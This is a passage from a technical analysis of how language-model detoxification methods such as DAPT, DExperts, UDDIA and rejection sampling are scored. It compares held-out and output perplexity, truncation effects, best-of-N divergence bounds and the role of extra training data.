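A researcher may instead want to know whether it is generally better to retrain a model or to steer its output. Differences in data matter for this question, because a weak method with suitable data can beat a strong method with unsuitable data. The researcher would need a matched-data comparison, in which every method gets the same extra data. Gehman and colleagues' early test came fairly close, since vocabulary shifting learned from a sample of the low-toxicity documents used for DAPT, though it also learned from toxic documents.

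Wang and colleagues applied this stricter standard when they compared DAPT with their own method, SGEAT. They filtered the text for both with the same toxicity classifier, and for one comparison they also trained DAPT on 50,000 documents instead of 150,000 to match SGEAT. They were testing the idea that self-generated text makes better training material. They were less strict when they compared fine-tuning with inference-time detoxification, although they used the DAPT model as the expert in DExperts.

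Yang and colleagues argue against abandoning inference-time methods, though they do not claim that these methods are better overall. Their reason is that the lowest toxicity in Wang and colleagues' table came from combining SGEAT with DExperts, which gave a toxicity probability of 14%, compared with 37% for SGEAT alone. They add that UDDIA's output still reads well. Human raters gave its fluency 3.77 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for the base model, though the UDDIA text they rated was generated with redo active.

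Yang and colleagues conclude that both families have "pros and cons". Domain-adaptive training generalises better, but it requires data preparation and further training. Inference-time methods remove the most toxicity and don't require developers to produce non-toxic training text, but their held-out perplexity is higher. Yang and colleagues count this as a drawback, so they accept that held-out perplexity matters when choosing a system. Their complaint about fairness is more relevant to whether Wang and colleagues' ranking shows that domain-adaptive training is the better idea.

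## Perplexity of existing text and perplexity of generated text

Inference-time methods do badly on the perplexity of held-out text, but some of them match or beat domain-adaptive training on the perplexity of generated text. The two measures use the same formula, but they are computed on different text, with probabilities from different models.

### Whose text and whose probabilities

Held-out perplexity uses text that people wrote and the probabilities of the modified model:

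held-out perplexity = exp( average of −log p_modified(token | preceding text), over tokens of human-written text )

Output perplexity uses text that the modified model wrote and the probabilities of a separate judge model:

output perplexity = exp( average of −log p_judge(token | preceding text), over tokens the modified model wrote )

A model therefore has high held-out perplexity if it gives a low probability to text people write, and high output perplexity if it generates text to which the judge model gives a low probability. The two results can be far apart. Suppose people use word A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and the judge model predicts them with exactly those probabilities.

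| Model | A | B | C | Held-out perplexity | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches human use | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| Bland | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 6.39 | 1.71 |
| Indiscriminate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3.00 | 3.82 |

The bland model generates A almost every time. It has the best output perplexity of the three and the worst held-out perplexity. A language model that continued every prompt with one of a few stock sentences would get similar results.

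Splitting each measure into two parts, entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, makes the reason clearer. Entropy is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities, so it measures how unpredictable a text is. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical.

log(held-out perplexity) = entropy of human text + KL(human ‖ modified model)

log(output perplexity) = entropy of the model's own text + KL(modified model ‖ judge)

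Detoxification cannot change the entropy of human text, so a model gets the lowest possible held-out perplexity by matching human writing exactly. But a model can lower the entropy of its own text by writing more predictably, which can bring its output perplexity as low as 1, so a model that matched human writing exactly would not have the lowest output perplexity.

A model can also do well on held-out text and badly on its own output. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 25 on both measures, and a fault then makes it draw one token in ten at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000. The probability it assigns to each token in an existing text falls by at most 10%, so held-out perplexity rises to 27.8 at most. Output perplexity rises to about 53, because the judge model's average loss on a random token is at least 10.8 nats.

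Text generated with nucleus sampling tends to be more predictable than human writing. Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter base model had a perplexity of 5.98 on documents it had generated for SGEAT and 7.93 on documents from OpenWebText. Some of the difference may come from subject matter, but the result suggests that generated text can have lower perplexity than human writing without being any better.

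The averaging method also affects the reported perplexity. Liu and colleagues computed a perplexity for each continuation and reported the mean, whereas the formulas above average the losses first. A few very strange continuations have much more influence on a mean of perplexities. If 99 continuations have a perplexity of 25 and one has a perplexity of 10,000, the mean is about 125. Averaging the losses first gives about 27 if the continuations are equally long. When Liu and colleagues used PPLM to make text more positive, the mean perplexity of its output was 142, compared with 29 for GPT-2. They traced the difference to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity.

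### How the ranking of DAPT and DExperts changes

Liu and colleagues tested GPT-2 Large on 10,000 non-toxic prompts and used GPT-2 XL as the judge model. Wang and colleagues tested their 1.3-billion-parameter model on the full set of prompts and on text held out from its training corpus. They also reported toxicity separately for non-toxic prompts, so the toxicity figures from the two studies can be compared.

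| Method | GPT-2 Large: toxicity probability | GPT-2 Large: output perplexity | 1.3B model: toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 1.3B model: held-out perplexity | 1.3B model: average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 25.45 | 0.51 | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DAPT | 0.36 | 31.21 | 0.33 | 10.40 | 54.7% |
| DExperts | 0.13 | 32.41 | 0.11 | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| GeDi | 0.22 | 60.03 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

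The two studies report nearly the same toxicity results but differ on how much DExperts reduces quality. In Liu and colleagues' results, DExperts has 4% higher perplexity than DAPT and about a third of its toxicity probability, so DExperts looks clearly better. In Wang and colleagues' results, DExperts has 91% higher perplexity than DAPT, so DAPT looks better unless low toxicity matters more than anything else.

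GeDi's output has almost twice the perplexity of DExperts' output and is also more toxic, which makes it harder to judge inference-time methods as a group.

Besides using different measures, the studies use different base models and different training texts for the expert and anti-expert. But the gap between output perplexity and held-out perplexity also appears with a single base model. For DExperts applied to GPT-2 Large, Liu and colleagues measured an output perplexity of 32.41, and Yang and colleagues measured a held-out perplexity of 45,707.

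The gap arises partly because DExperts generates text only from tokens in the base model's nucleus. If it makes one of these tokens very improbable, it usually generates another to which the base model also assigned a high probability. GPT-2 XL is a larger model of the same family, so it will often give that other token a reasonable probability too. Avoiding a token therefore raises output perplexity only slightly. When DExperts is scored on existing text, it can't replace the tokens it has made improbable, so each one adds a large loss.

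Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against another possible explanation, that the output is bland. They counted the distinct three-word sequences in the 25 continuations of each prompt, relative to the length of the text, and got 0.84 for both DExperts and DAPT and 0.85 for the base model.

### Task accuracy

The rise in held-out perplexity has practical consequences, as the accuracy figures show. Wang and colleagues averaged nine tests of reading comprehension, inference and common sense. On four of them (BoolQ, ANLI, HANS and WiC), the base model does little or no better than always giving the same answer, so it has almost no room to get worse. On the other five, average accuracy falls from 58.8% to 44.0% under DExperts, while DAPT scores 59.0%.

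| Test | Base model | DAPT | DExperts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.7% | 73.6% | 52.6% | 50% |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 56.7% | 57.2% | 30.5% | 25% |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 40.8% | 40.1% | 25.3% | 25% |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 59.0% | 60.0% | 53.4% | 50% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 63.9% | 64.1% | 58.0% | near 0% |

DExperts falls to roughly chance accuracy on PIQA and RACE and not far above chance on HellaSwag. These three tests compare the probabilities the model gives to several written-out answers, often whole phrases or sentences, and take the most probable as its choice. Accuracy therefore depends on how the model scores existing text, as held-out perplexity does, so the two results aren't fully independent. The loss of accuracy is still real for anyone who uses a model this way.

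A developer could avoid it by switching DExperts off for such tasks, because DExperts leaves the base model's weights unchanged. Held-out perplexity and task accuracy therefore matter most when one detoxified model must be used for every task. For a system that only continues text, the quality of the continuations matters more.

### UDDIA's perplexity threshold

Output perplexity is a weak guide to the quality of continuations if a method uses perplexity to choose them. UDDIA's output perplexity is 22.64, lower than the 25.45 of the base model it modifies. Yang and colleagues suggest that the toxicity classifier may steer the model towards less toxic and more natural sentences.

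Their own experiments suggest that the low perplexity comes instead from redo, which rejects continuations with a perplexity above the threshold. On 1,000 prompts, UDDIA's output perplexity more than doubled without redo, although the classifier was the same. If the classifier made the text more natural, the version without redo should also have had low perplexity.

The pseudocode in Yang and colleagues' appendix shows that redo compares the threshold with perplexity under the original base model, which is GPT-2 Large in the detoxification experiments. For the published results, GPT-2 XL scores the finished text. UDDIA therefore doesn't select on exactly the number that Yang and colleagues report, but the two models belong to the same family, and a continuation that has low probability under one will usually have low probability under the other.

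This kind of selection lowers the average even if the model doesn't improve. Suppose a model writes continuations with perplexities of 15, 25 and 35 equally often, which gives a mean of 25. If the software redraws every continuation above 30, the mean falls to 20. The effect is larger when a few continuations have extremely high perplexity, because they dominate the mean.

Liu and colleagues, who produced the other methods' scores, did not filter continuations by perplexity, so UDDIA's lead over DAPT is not a like-for-like result. A fairer test would apply the same threshold to every method. DExperts could use a procedure close to redo by lowering its strength setting, α, with each new attempt.

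Redo is a legitimate part of UDDIA, since users would receive the selected text. It also barely affects toxicity. In the test on 1,000 prompts, with five continuations each, the toxicity probability was 4.3% with redo and 4.0% without it. But a method that discards high-perplexity text will almost automatically have low output perplexity, so a low score is weak evidence that the text is good.

Yang and colleagues' results for African American Vernacular English show a possible effect of a fixed threshold. They used 2,019 pairs of prompts, each with one prompt in this dialect and one in standard American English.

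| Method | Output perplexity, standard English | Output perplexity, African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 26.63 | 60.22 |
| DAPT | 38.19 | 51.41 |
| DExperts | 33.78 | 73.09 |
| UDDIA | 22.58 | 28.22 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the high figures for the dialect to its scarcity in the training data, and credit redo with making UDDIA's text more fluent. But redo may only have made the text closer to standard English, and output perplexity can't be used to tell the difference. A threshold that suits standard English would reject many ordinary continuations in the dialect, and UDDIA did take about 50% longer per token on these prompts.

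### Human ratings and MAUVE

Human ratings don't depend on any model's probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' test, three people rated 200 samples from each system for fluency. DExperts scored 3.71 out of 5, below UDDIA's 3.77 and GPT-2's 3.86. UDDIA does better than GPT-2 on output perplexity, but the raters found it slightly less fluent. The differences in ratings are small, and Yang and colleagues mark only UDDIA's toxicity rating as statistically significant.

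Liu and colleagues also asked crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pairs of continuations for 120 prompts. The workers judged DExperts to be about as fluent as GPT-2, although its output perplexity is 27% higher. The very high held-out perplexity of DExperts evidently didn't make short continuations read badly.

Yang and colleagues also compared the human ratings with perplexity sentence by sentence and found a correlation of 0.41, which they call moderate. Perplexity therefore accounts for roughly 17% of the variation in the ratings (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Averages over thousands of continuations could be more reliable than scores for single sentences because random errors cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove the systematic error that a method introduces when it selects text by perplexity.

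A sample from Yang and colleagues' debiasing experiments shows how predictable text can be poor text. In a test of a version of Trigger, the model continued "The man was described as" with "having a mean plasma level of 0.5% and a mean plasma concentration". On simple prompts about men and women, Trigger's average output perplexity was 9.09, lower, and so better, than the base model's 10.77. But its language-modelling score on StereoSet, a benchmark for stereotypes, was worse, at 64.8 against 68.9. This score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one.

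Yang and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity is an imperfect measure of quality, citing Pillutla and colleagues (2021) and Ke and colleagues (2022) on its limits. They defend it as common practice and as a sign of how close the text has stayed to what GPT-2 would write. The second point reasonably describes what output perplexity measures when GPT-2 scores the text, so good writing unlike GPT-2's would score badly.

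They also used MAUVE, a measure proposed by Pillutla and colleagues, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human ones and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A model loses points for writing things that people don't write and for failing to write things that they do, so a bland model should score poorly.

UDDIA scored 0.438 on MAUVE, the base model 0.416, and A-INLP, another inference-time debiasing method, 0.334. Yang and colleagues take this to confirm their quality results. But they computed MAUVE only on text from the gender-debiasing experiments, and the debiasing version of UDDIA doesn't rely on redo. The scores therefore provide no evidence about the detoxified text that redo selected.

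### Quality measures in recent papers

Output perplexity is still in use. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) measures quality with it, using a larger model from the same family as the judge. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scores text from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's figures for different model families therefore come from different judges and are not directly comparable.

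The paper also shows how much output perplexity depends on the way text is generated. It reports an output perplexity of 4.13 for GPT-2 Large, compared with Liu and colleagues' 25.45 for the same model. Its prompts are more provocative, but the main reason is probably the temperature, the number that the logits are divided by before the softmax. Liu and colleagues left it at 1, which has no effect. The 2026 experiments set it to 0.1, so a token that would have been twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable. The model then nearly always picks the most probable token, which makes its text highly predictable.

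TIDE, the method in the 2026 paper, adjusts the prompt's numerical representation until Perspective API scores the continuation below 0.5. Perspective API also produces the toxicity results, which creates the same kind of problem for toxicity as redo does for perplexity. When the researchers rescored the text with a different classifier, Detoxify, TIDE still had lower toxicity than other methods at similar perplexity. A comparable check on UDDIA would measure perplexity with a model from outside the GPT-2 family.

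In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with an inference-time method. DPO fine-tunes a model on pairs of texts to favour one over the other, while the inference-time method edits the network's internal activations and leaves the weights alone. They measured quality with the logarithm of perplexity on WikiText-2 and an F1 score, which measures how many tokens the model's text shares with real Wikipedia sentences. They describe the perplexity as that of "generated tokens" on WikiText-2, which leaves it unclear whether they scored the existing text or the models' own.

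For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, they report results at equal toxicity:

| Method | Toxicity score | Log perplexity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.496 | 1.94 | 7.0 | 0.225 |
| DPO | 0.241 | 2.69 | 14.7 | 0.221 |
| Activation editing | 0.241 | 1.96 | 7.1 | 0.196 |

Activation editing keeps perplexity almost at the base model's level, whereas DPO doubles it. But DPO keeps F1 close to the base model's, while activation editing lowers it by about 13%. In the study's other three models, activation editing at the same strength also has lower perplexity and lower F1 than DPO.

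## Whether a decoding procedure has a perplexity at all

To compute held-out perplexity, researchers need a probability for every token of a fixed text. A domain-adapted model provides these directly. An inference-time method provides them only if it can run on text it did not generate, and the perplexity is finite only if no token in that text has zero probability. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list a perplexity for every method they tested on their 1.3-billion-parameter model, including two that don't meet these conditions.

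| Method | Toxicity probability, all prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Held-out perplexity | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59% | 51% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| Word banning | 56% | 47% | ∞ | 54.3% |
| Rejection sampling | 39% | 28% | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| SGEAT (augmented) | 37% | 26% | 11.19 | 54.4% |
| SGEAT + rejection sampling | 21% | 11% | 11.19 | 54.4% |

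Word banning changes toxicity least and has infinite perplexity. Rejection sampling lowers the toxicity probability by 20 percentage points and has exactly the base model's perplexity. If we judged quality by these perplexities, word banning would be the worst possible method and rejection sampling would not reduce quality at all.

### Banned words and truncated vocabularies

A single banned word in the held-out text makes its perplexity infinite, whether the list contains one word from the text or half the vocabulary. Banning words slightly lowers perplexity on passages that contain none of them, because the other tokens gain the probability that the banned words lose. If the banned words had 0.1% of the probability on average, perplexity on such passages would fall by about 0.1%.

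Nucleus sampling also sets token probabilities to zero, and far more of them. Liu and colleagues used it with a cut-off of 0.9 for every method they tested, including DAPT. If a model's probabilities matched human usage, up to 10% of the tokens in human text would fall outside the nucleus, and as few as 12% of 20-token passages (0.9²⁰) would contain no such tokens. The base model and DAPT therefore also have infinite held-out perplexity when decoded as they are in a toxicity test.

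Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) point out in *Sparse Text Generation* that researchers usually avoid this problem by generating text from the truncated probabilities and computing perplexity from the full ones. A method's toxicity and perplexity figures then describe two slightly different systems. The difference matters little when comparing DAPT with the base model, because switching off truncation changes both in the same way.

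Truncation matters more for DExperts, where it limits what the expert and anti-expert can do. Suppose the base model gives a token a probability of 0.00001, and the expert gives it 300 times the anti-expert's probability. With α at 2, the token's weight rises by a factor of 90,000, to 0.9. If the other tokens' weights still add up to about 1, this token gets 47% of the probability, and the loss on any other token rises by 0.64 nats. This can't happen during generation, because DExperts removes such tokens before it combines the three models. DExperts' held-out perplexity on WikiText-2 is very high but finite, so it must have been computed without truncation, and tokens like this one may be part of the reason it is so high.

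A change in a method's strength can cause a similar mismatch. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) measured GeDi's held-out perplexity with its strength setting, ω, at 0.3, because the default of 30 gave nearly infinite values. If a token has a one-in-three chance of belonging to non-toxic text, GeDi multiplies its probability by 0.72 when ω is 0.3 and by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ when ω is 30. The second factor adds 33 nats to the loss before rescaling. Xu and colleagues otherwise kept the original papers' settings to generate text, so their perplexity figure for GeDi describes a much weaker intervention than the one they used for generation.

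### Methods that need a finished continuation

UDDIA's redo mechanism needs a finished continuation, so Yang and colleagues measured held-out perplexity without it. They report the same perplexity, 1,580.20, for the detoxification version and for a version that also reduces social bias. This suggests that the configuration they scored left out whatever differs between the two versions.

UDDIA with redo still has a probability for each complete continuation, even though nobody can practically compute its probability for each token. Let p₁(x) be the probability of continuation x at the first setting, p₂(x) its probability at the second, and so on. Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the shares of continuations at each setting that meet the perplexity threshold. If x meets the threshold, then:

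P(x) = p₁(x) + (1 − a₁) p₂(x) + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) p₃(x) + …

The second term is the chance that the first attempt fails and the second produces x. Researchers could compute p₁, p₂ and the rest by teacher forcing, and estimate the shares by generating text. Every term after the first is zero or positive, so redo never lowers the probability of a continuation that meets the threshold. For such text, 1,580.20 overstates UDDIA's perplexity.

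Redo outputs a continuation above the threshold only if every attempt fails and that continuation has the lowest perplexity among them. Some ordinary human-written passages would exceed the main experiments' thresholds of 30 and 40, and redo could make these much less probable. It is therefore unclear whether redo would lower or raise held-out perplexity overall.

TIDE, the method in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, has the same difficulty because it relies on the toxicity scores of finished continuations. If the continuation is fixed in advance, its score never changes, so TIDE has nothing to optimise.

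### The perplexity of rejection sampling

Xu and colleagues left their filter, which generates 10 continuations and returns the least toxic, out of their perplexity results because they reasoned that a filter applied after decoding has the base model's perplexity. The 10.18 that Wang and colleagues report for rejection sampling is consistent with this reasoning. Rejection sampling leaves the weights and token probabilities unchanged, but it reduces toxicity by changing how often each continuation reaches the user. Crowdworkers in Xu and colleagues' study also rated the filtered text as less fluent than GPT-2's, although the two supposedly have the same perplexity.

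The new probabilities are easy to derive for Wang and colleagues' procedure, which stops at the first non-toxic continuation and makes at most K attempts. Suppose a share z of the base model's continuations of a prompt is non-toxic, and x is one of them, with probability p(x). The first attempt produces x with probability p(x). The second does so with probability (1 − z) p(x), because the first must have been toxic, and the third with probability (1 − z)² p(x). The sum over K attempts is:

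P(x) = p(x) × (1 − (1 − z)^K) / z

If half of the continuations are non-toxic (z = 0.5) and the procedure allows four attempts (K = 4), x becomes 1.875 times as probable. Over 20 tokens, this lowers perplexity by about 3%, since 1.875^(−1/20) is 0.969. If only 10% of the continuations are non-toxic, x becomes 3.44 times as probable and perplexity falls by 6%. The factor cannot exceed K, so with four attempts perplexity over 20 tokens can fall by at most 7%.

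Toxic text becomes less probable. A toxic continuation reaches the user only if all four attempts are toxic and it has the lowest toxicity score of the four. If w is the share of all continuations that are more toxic than this one, its probability is multiplied by about 4w³, provided that no single continuation is very probable. This factor is close to zero for the most toxic continuations. When z is 0.5, the median toxic continuation has a w of 0.25, so its probability falls to a sixteenth of its original value and its perplexity over 20 tokens rises by 15%.

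The perplexity of a whole held-out text depends on how much toxic material it contains. If human text were distributed exactly like the base model's output, any change to the model's probabilities would raise the average loss, because the true probabilities give the lowest average loss. In the example with z at 0.5, average perplexity rises by about 8%. With 4% toxic continuations, close to the rate that Surana and colleagues measured for GPT-2 on non-toxic prompts, it rises by about 2%.

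A 2% increase would raise rejection sampling's perplexity from 10.18 to about 10.4, roughly equal to DAPT's 10.40 in Wang and colleagues' results. This rough estimate assumes that researchers score the text in 20-token pieces and that every prompt carries the same risk. The increase would be smaller if the risk were concentrated in a few prompts. But the estimate is enough to show that rejection sampling's small advantage over DAPT is not evidence that its text is closer to human writing.

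### The bound for best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling, which Xu and colleagues used, generates N continuations and returns the one with the best score. Researchers often describe its effect by the KL divergence between its output distribution and the base model's. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. Several papers from 2020 onwards gave this upper bound as the exact value.

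Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N returns the better output almost every time, so the divergence approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when each possible output is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to include the same one twice, which is usually true of 20-token continuations at ordinary sampling settings. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extended the bound to scoring functions that allow ties and identified conditions under which it is exact.

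This bound applies to text that the best-of-N procedure generates, so it is relevant to output perplexity. For held-out perplexity, the divergence in the opposite direction matters, because the procedure has to predict text it did not generate. Mroueh's bound for that direction is N − 1 − log N, which grows much faster than the first.

| N | Bound relevant to generated text (nats) | Bound relevant to held-out text (nats) |
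|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 6.70 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 94.39 |

The bounds differ because best-of-N almost never returns a continuation that scores badly, even if it is common in the base model's output. Such continuations add almost nothing to the first divergence because they hardly ever appear in the generated text, but each one that occurs in held-out text adds a large loss.

Both bounds apply to a whole continuation. Xu and colleagues' filter chose among 10 continuations of 30 tokens, so the bound for held-out text is 0.22 nats per token. If human text resembled the base model's output and came in 30-token pieces, the filter could raise perplexity by up to 25%.

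### Smoothed perplexity

Martins and colleagues propose a way to compute a finite perplexity when some tokens have zero probability. Their ε-perplexity adds a small number, ε, to the probability of every token and then rescales:

smoothed probability = (p + ε) / (1 + ε × vocabulary size)

With GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 and ε at one in a million, a banned token gets a probability of about 0.00000095 and a loss of 13.9 nats. The perplexity depends heavily on ε if the method excludes many of the tokens in a text. If truncation excludes 10% of them, reducing ε from one in a million to one in a billion adds 6.9 nats to the loss on each excluded token and nearly doubles the perplexity. If only one token in 1,000 is a banned word, the same change has little effect on the perplexity.

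Martins and colleagues calculate the ε that gives the lowest perplexity on the text instead of choosing it by hand. They acknowledge that the measure still scores a modified version of the method. Smoothing also gives all excluded tokens the same probability, whether they were barely excluded or wholly implausible.

*Sparse Text Generation* also offers two measures that stay finite when the model gives the true next token zero probability. The first is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's prediction and the true token, which is at least 0 and at most 0.69 per token, so a banned word no longer adds an infinite penalty. The second, the sparsemax score, adds the probability of the true token to a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability. It ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. However, a model that spreads its probability evenly over a large vocabulary scores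 about 0.5, while a model that puts all its probability on one token at each step and is right 40% of the time scores 0.4. Neither measure can be compared with published perplexities.

Smoothed measures can still show what truncation does. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (2023) uses them to study rules that change a model's probabilities before a token is drawn. Stronger changes generally made reference text harder to predict but made generated text more probable under the reference distribution. Held-out and output perplexity can therefore move in opposite directions even when nobody is trying to reduce toxicity.

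Researchers are still developing decoding rules that give some tokens zero probability. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) discusses sparsemax decoding, which replaces softmax with a function that can assign exactly zero to low-scoring tokens.

### Estimates for whole texts

Methods that accept or reject finished text need a probability for the whole text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, worked this out for a filter that always accepts non-toxic text and accepts toxic text with a small probability ε (unrelated to the ε used in smoothing):

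P(x) = p(x) × acceptance probability of x / average acceptance probability

Researchers can estimate the average by generating many texts and running the filter on them. Even without that estimate, Welbl and colleagues show that the filter can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. If ε is one in 100 million, the maximum is 0.92 nats per token for a 20-token text, enough to multiply perplexity by 2.5. For a 1,000-token text it is 0.018 nats, which would raise perplexity by about 2%. The maximum falls with length because the filter's penalty applies once per text, whereas a method such as DExperts can add to the loss at every token.

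Welbl and colleagues also estimated the effect of best-of-4 sampling on Wikipedia sentences about actors and people of different ethnic backgrounds. The loss rose by 0.09 to 0.13 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 9% to 14%. These are upper limits because they left out a scaling factor that would make every text more probable. For best-of-4, the factor is about 4 if no single text is very probable, and including it would lower the estimate for a 20-token sentence by 0.07 nats per token.

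A filtering method can have serious faults that barely change its loss. Welbl and colleagues give the example of a classifier that flags every text mentioning a female actor. A filter using it would almost never return such a text, but the bound on the loss would stay the same. A low perplexity for a filtering method is therefore weak evidence that it still covers the full range of human writing.

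### Terms for a held-out comparison

DAPT and SGEAT can be compared directly on held-out perplexity. Self-debiasing can be too, because its minimum factor of 0.01 keeps every probability above zero. PPLM can also be included, because it can adjust its internal state while reading a fixed text. The other methods need more careful treatment.

| Method | Suitable measure | What researchers should report |
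|---|---|---|
| DExperts, GeDi | Ordinary perplexity without truncation or filtering | The strength setting, which should match the toxicity test |
| Word banning | Smoothed perplexity | The value of ε and the share of tokens banned |
| Rejection sampling, best-of-N | Estimate for whole continuations | The length of the continuations and the number of attempts |
| UDDIA without redo | Ordinary perplexity | Toxicity results that also exclude redo |
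| UDDIA with redo | Estimate for whole continuations | The threshold and the share of attempts that meet it |

Researchers should turn off truncation for every method, including the base model and DAPT, when they measure perplexity. For DExperts, it would also help to report toxicity without truncation, so that both figures describe the same system. Researchers can compare estimates for whole continuations with ordinary perplexities only if they divide the held-out text into pieces as long as the continuations in the toxicity test. Otherwise, a filter could appear to do almost no harm to perplexity just because the scored documents were long.

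## Extra data: who uses it and whether it lowers perplexity

Two methods scored on the same text in the same way may still have learned from different data. Most inference-time methods use extra data, as domain-adaptive training does, and further training usually raises perplexity slightly, by an amount that depends on the choice of text. Yang and colleagues' objection therefore depends on two assumptions that usually don't hold, that only domain-adaptive training gets extra data and that this data lowers held-out perplexity.

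### What each method learns from

Nearly every method in either family depends on text that people or a classifier have sorted by toxicity.

| Method | Extra data | What the data changes |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | About 150,000 web documents (63 million tokens) chosen by Perspective API | The base model's weights |
| SGEAT | 50,000 documents written by the base model and chosen by Perspective API | The base model's weights |
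| DExperts, original version | About 1.4 million non-toxic and 160,000 toxic comments (102 million tokens) labelled by people | The expert and anti-expert |
| DExperts, Wang and colleagues' version | DAPT's 150,000 documents and 150,000 toxic web documents | The expert and anti-expert |
| Vocabulary shifting | A sample of toxic and non-toxic web documents | A fixed adjustment for each token |
| GeDi | Labelled toxic and non-toxic text | A second language model |
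| PPLM, UDDIA (detoxification) | Labelled comments | A small classifier |
| Rejection sampling, TIDE | Toxicity scores for the generated text | Nothing |
| Word banning | A list of words | Nothing |
| Self-debiasing | A short description of the unwanted text | Nothing |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DExperts used about 60% more tokens than DAPT. An appendix lists 1.3 million documents for DAPT instead of 150,000, but DAPT's 63 million tokens would then average only 48 per document. The premise that only domain-adaptive training gets extra data is therefore wrong for DExperts, which had the highest perplexity in Yang and colleagues' detoxification test.

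DAPT also depends on labelled comments, though less directly, through Perspective API. Xu and colleagues note that all four methods they tested, including DAPT, rely on labelled toxic and non-toxic text.

GPT-2 had probably already seen some of DAPT's documents, because they come from OpenWebText, which partly overlaps with GPT-2's training corpus. For those documents, the new information is mainly their low toxicity scores from Perspective API.

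Inference-time methods can work with little data. Liu and colleagues trained DExperts' experts and anti-experts on five amounts of text, the smallest being 40,960 tokens, or about 650 comments. Even that amount reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, which is below DAPT's, and adding comments reduced it further. A larger supply of text therefore doesn't fully explain DExperts' low toxicity.

Self-debiasing needs no training text, but it relies on what the base model learned in pretraining. Schick and colleagues tested whether models could recognise six kinds of unwanted text, such as threats and profanity, from a short description of each. The smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance on any of the six. GPT-2 XL was right 72.7% of the time on average, and the largest model tested, an 11-billion-parameter T5, 87.3%. A method that uses no extra data may therefore need a larger base model.

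### Perplexity after further training

Gehman and colleagues found that DAPT had higher perplexity than the base model on held-out documents from GPT-2's corpus. If extra data gave DAPT an advantage over the base model, its perplexity should have been lower.

| Model | Further training | Held-out perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 18.04 | |
| DAPT | Least toxic 2% of documents | 18.57 | +2.9% |
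| Toxic DAPT | Most toxic 2% of documents | 18.53 | +2.7% |
| Attribute conditioning | Random documents with toxicity markers | 18.91 | +4.8% |

Training on the most toxic documents raised perplexity by almost the same amount as training on the least toxic, so the loss of toxic language is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. GPT-2 had already learned from millions of similar documents, and three more passes over a small selection probably overfitted it to that selection. Attribute conditioning used a random sample, but its perplexity rose more, perhaps because the non-toxic marker in front of each test document was a poor predictor of the text that followed.

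Wang and colleagues also found that DAPT and the augmented version of SGEAT both had higher perplexity than the base model at all five model sizes.

| Model size | Perplexity: base | Perplexity: DAPT | Perplexity: SGEAT | Toxicity probability: base | Toxicity probability: DAPT | Toxicity probability: SGEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 17.76 | 17.97 | 19.55 | 57% | 37% | 30% |
| 357M | 13.18 | 13.33 | 14.39 | 58% | 43% | 36% |
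| 1.3B | 10.18 | 10.40 | 11.19 | 59% | 43% | 37% |
| 8.3B | 7.86 | 8.12 | 8.91 | 59% | 45% | 38% |
| 530B | 6.27 | 7.32 | 7.86 | 59% | 49% | 43% |

DAPT raised perplexity by 1% to 3% in the four smaller models and by 17% in the largest. SGEAT raised it by 9% to 13% in the smaller models and by 25% in the largest. DAPT's perplexity scores are therefore good because it raised perplexity only a little, not because the extra data lowered it.

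Perplexity seems to depend more on how far training moves the model than on how much text it uses. When Wang and colleagues doubled SGEAT's training set for the 530-billion-parameter model to 100,000 documents, perplexity rose only from 7.86 to 7.92. When they kept the 50,000 documents but trained for five epochs rather than three, perplexity rose to 9.63. Toxicity probability fell from 43% to 39% with the extra epochs and to 41% with the larger training set.

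Their results with adapters are further evidence. Training only these small added layers on the same documents lowered the largest DAPT model's perplexity from 7.32 to 6.69 and left its toxicity probability at 49%. For SGEAT, adapters reduced perplexity from 7.86 to 7.22 and toxicity probability from 43% to 41%. The data was the same in each pair, so the lower perplexity must come from how the model was trained.

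### Web text, comments and self-generated text

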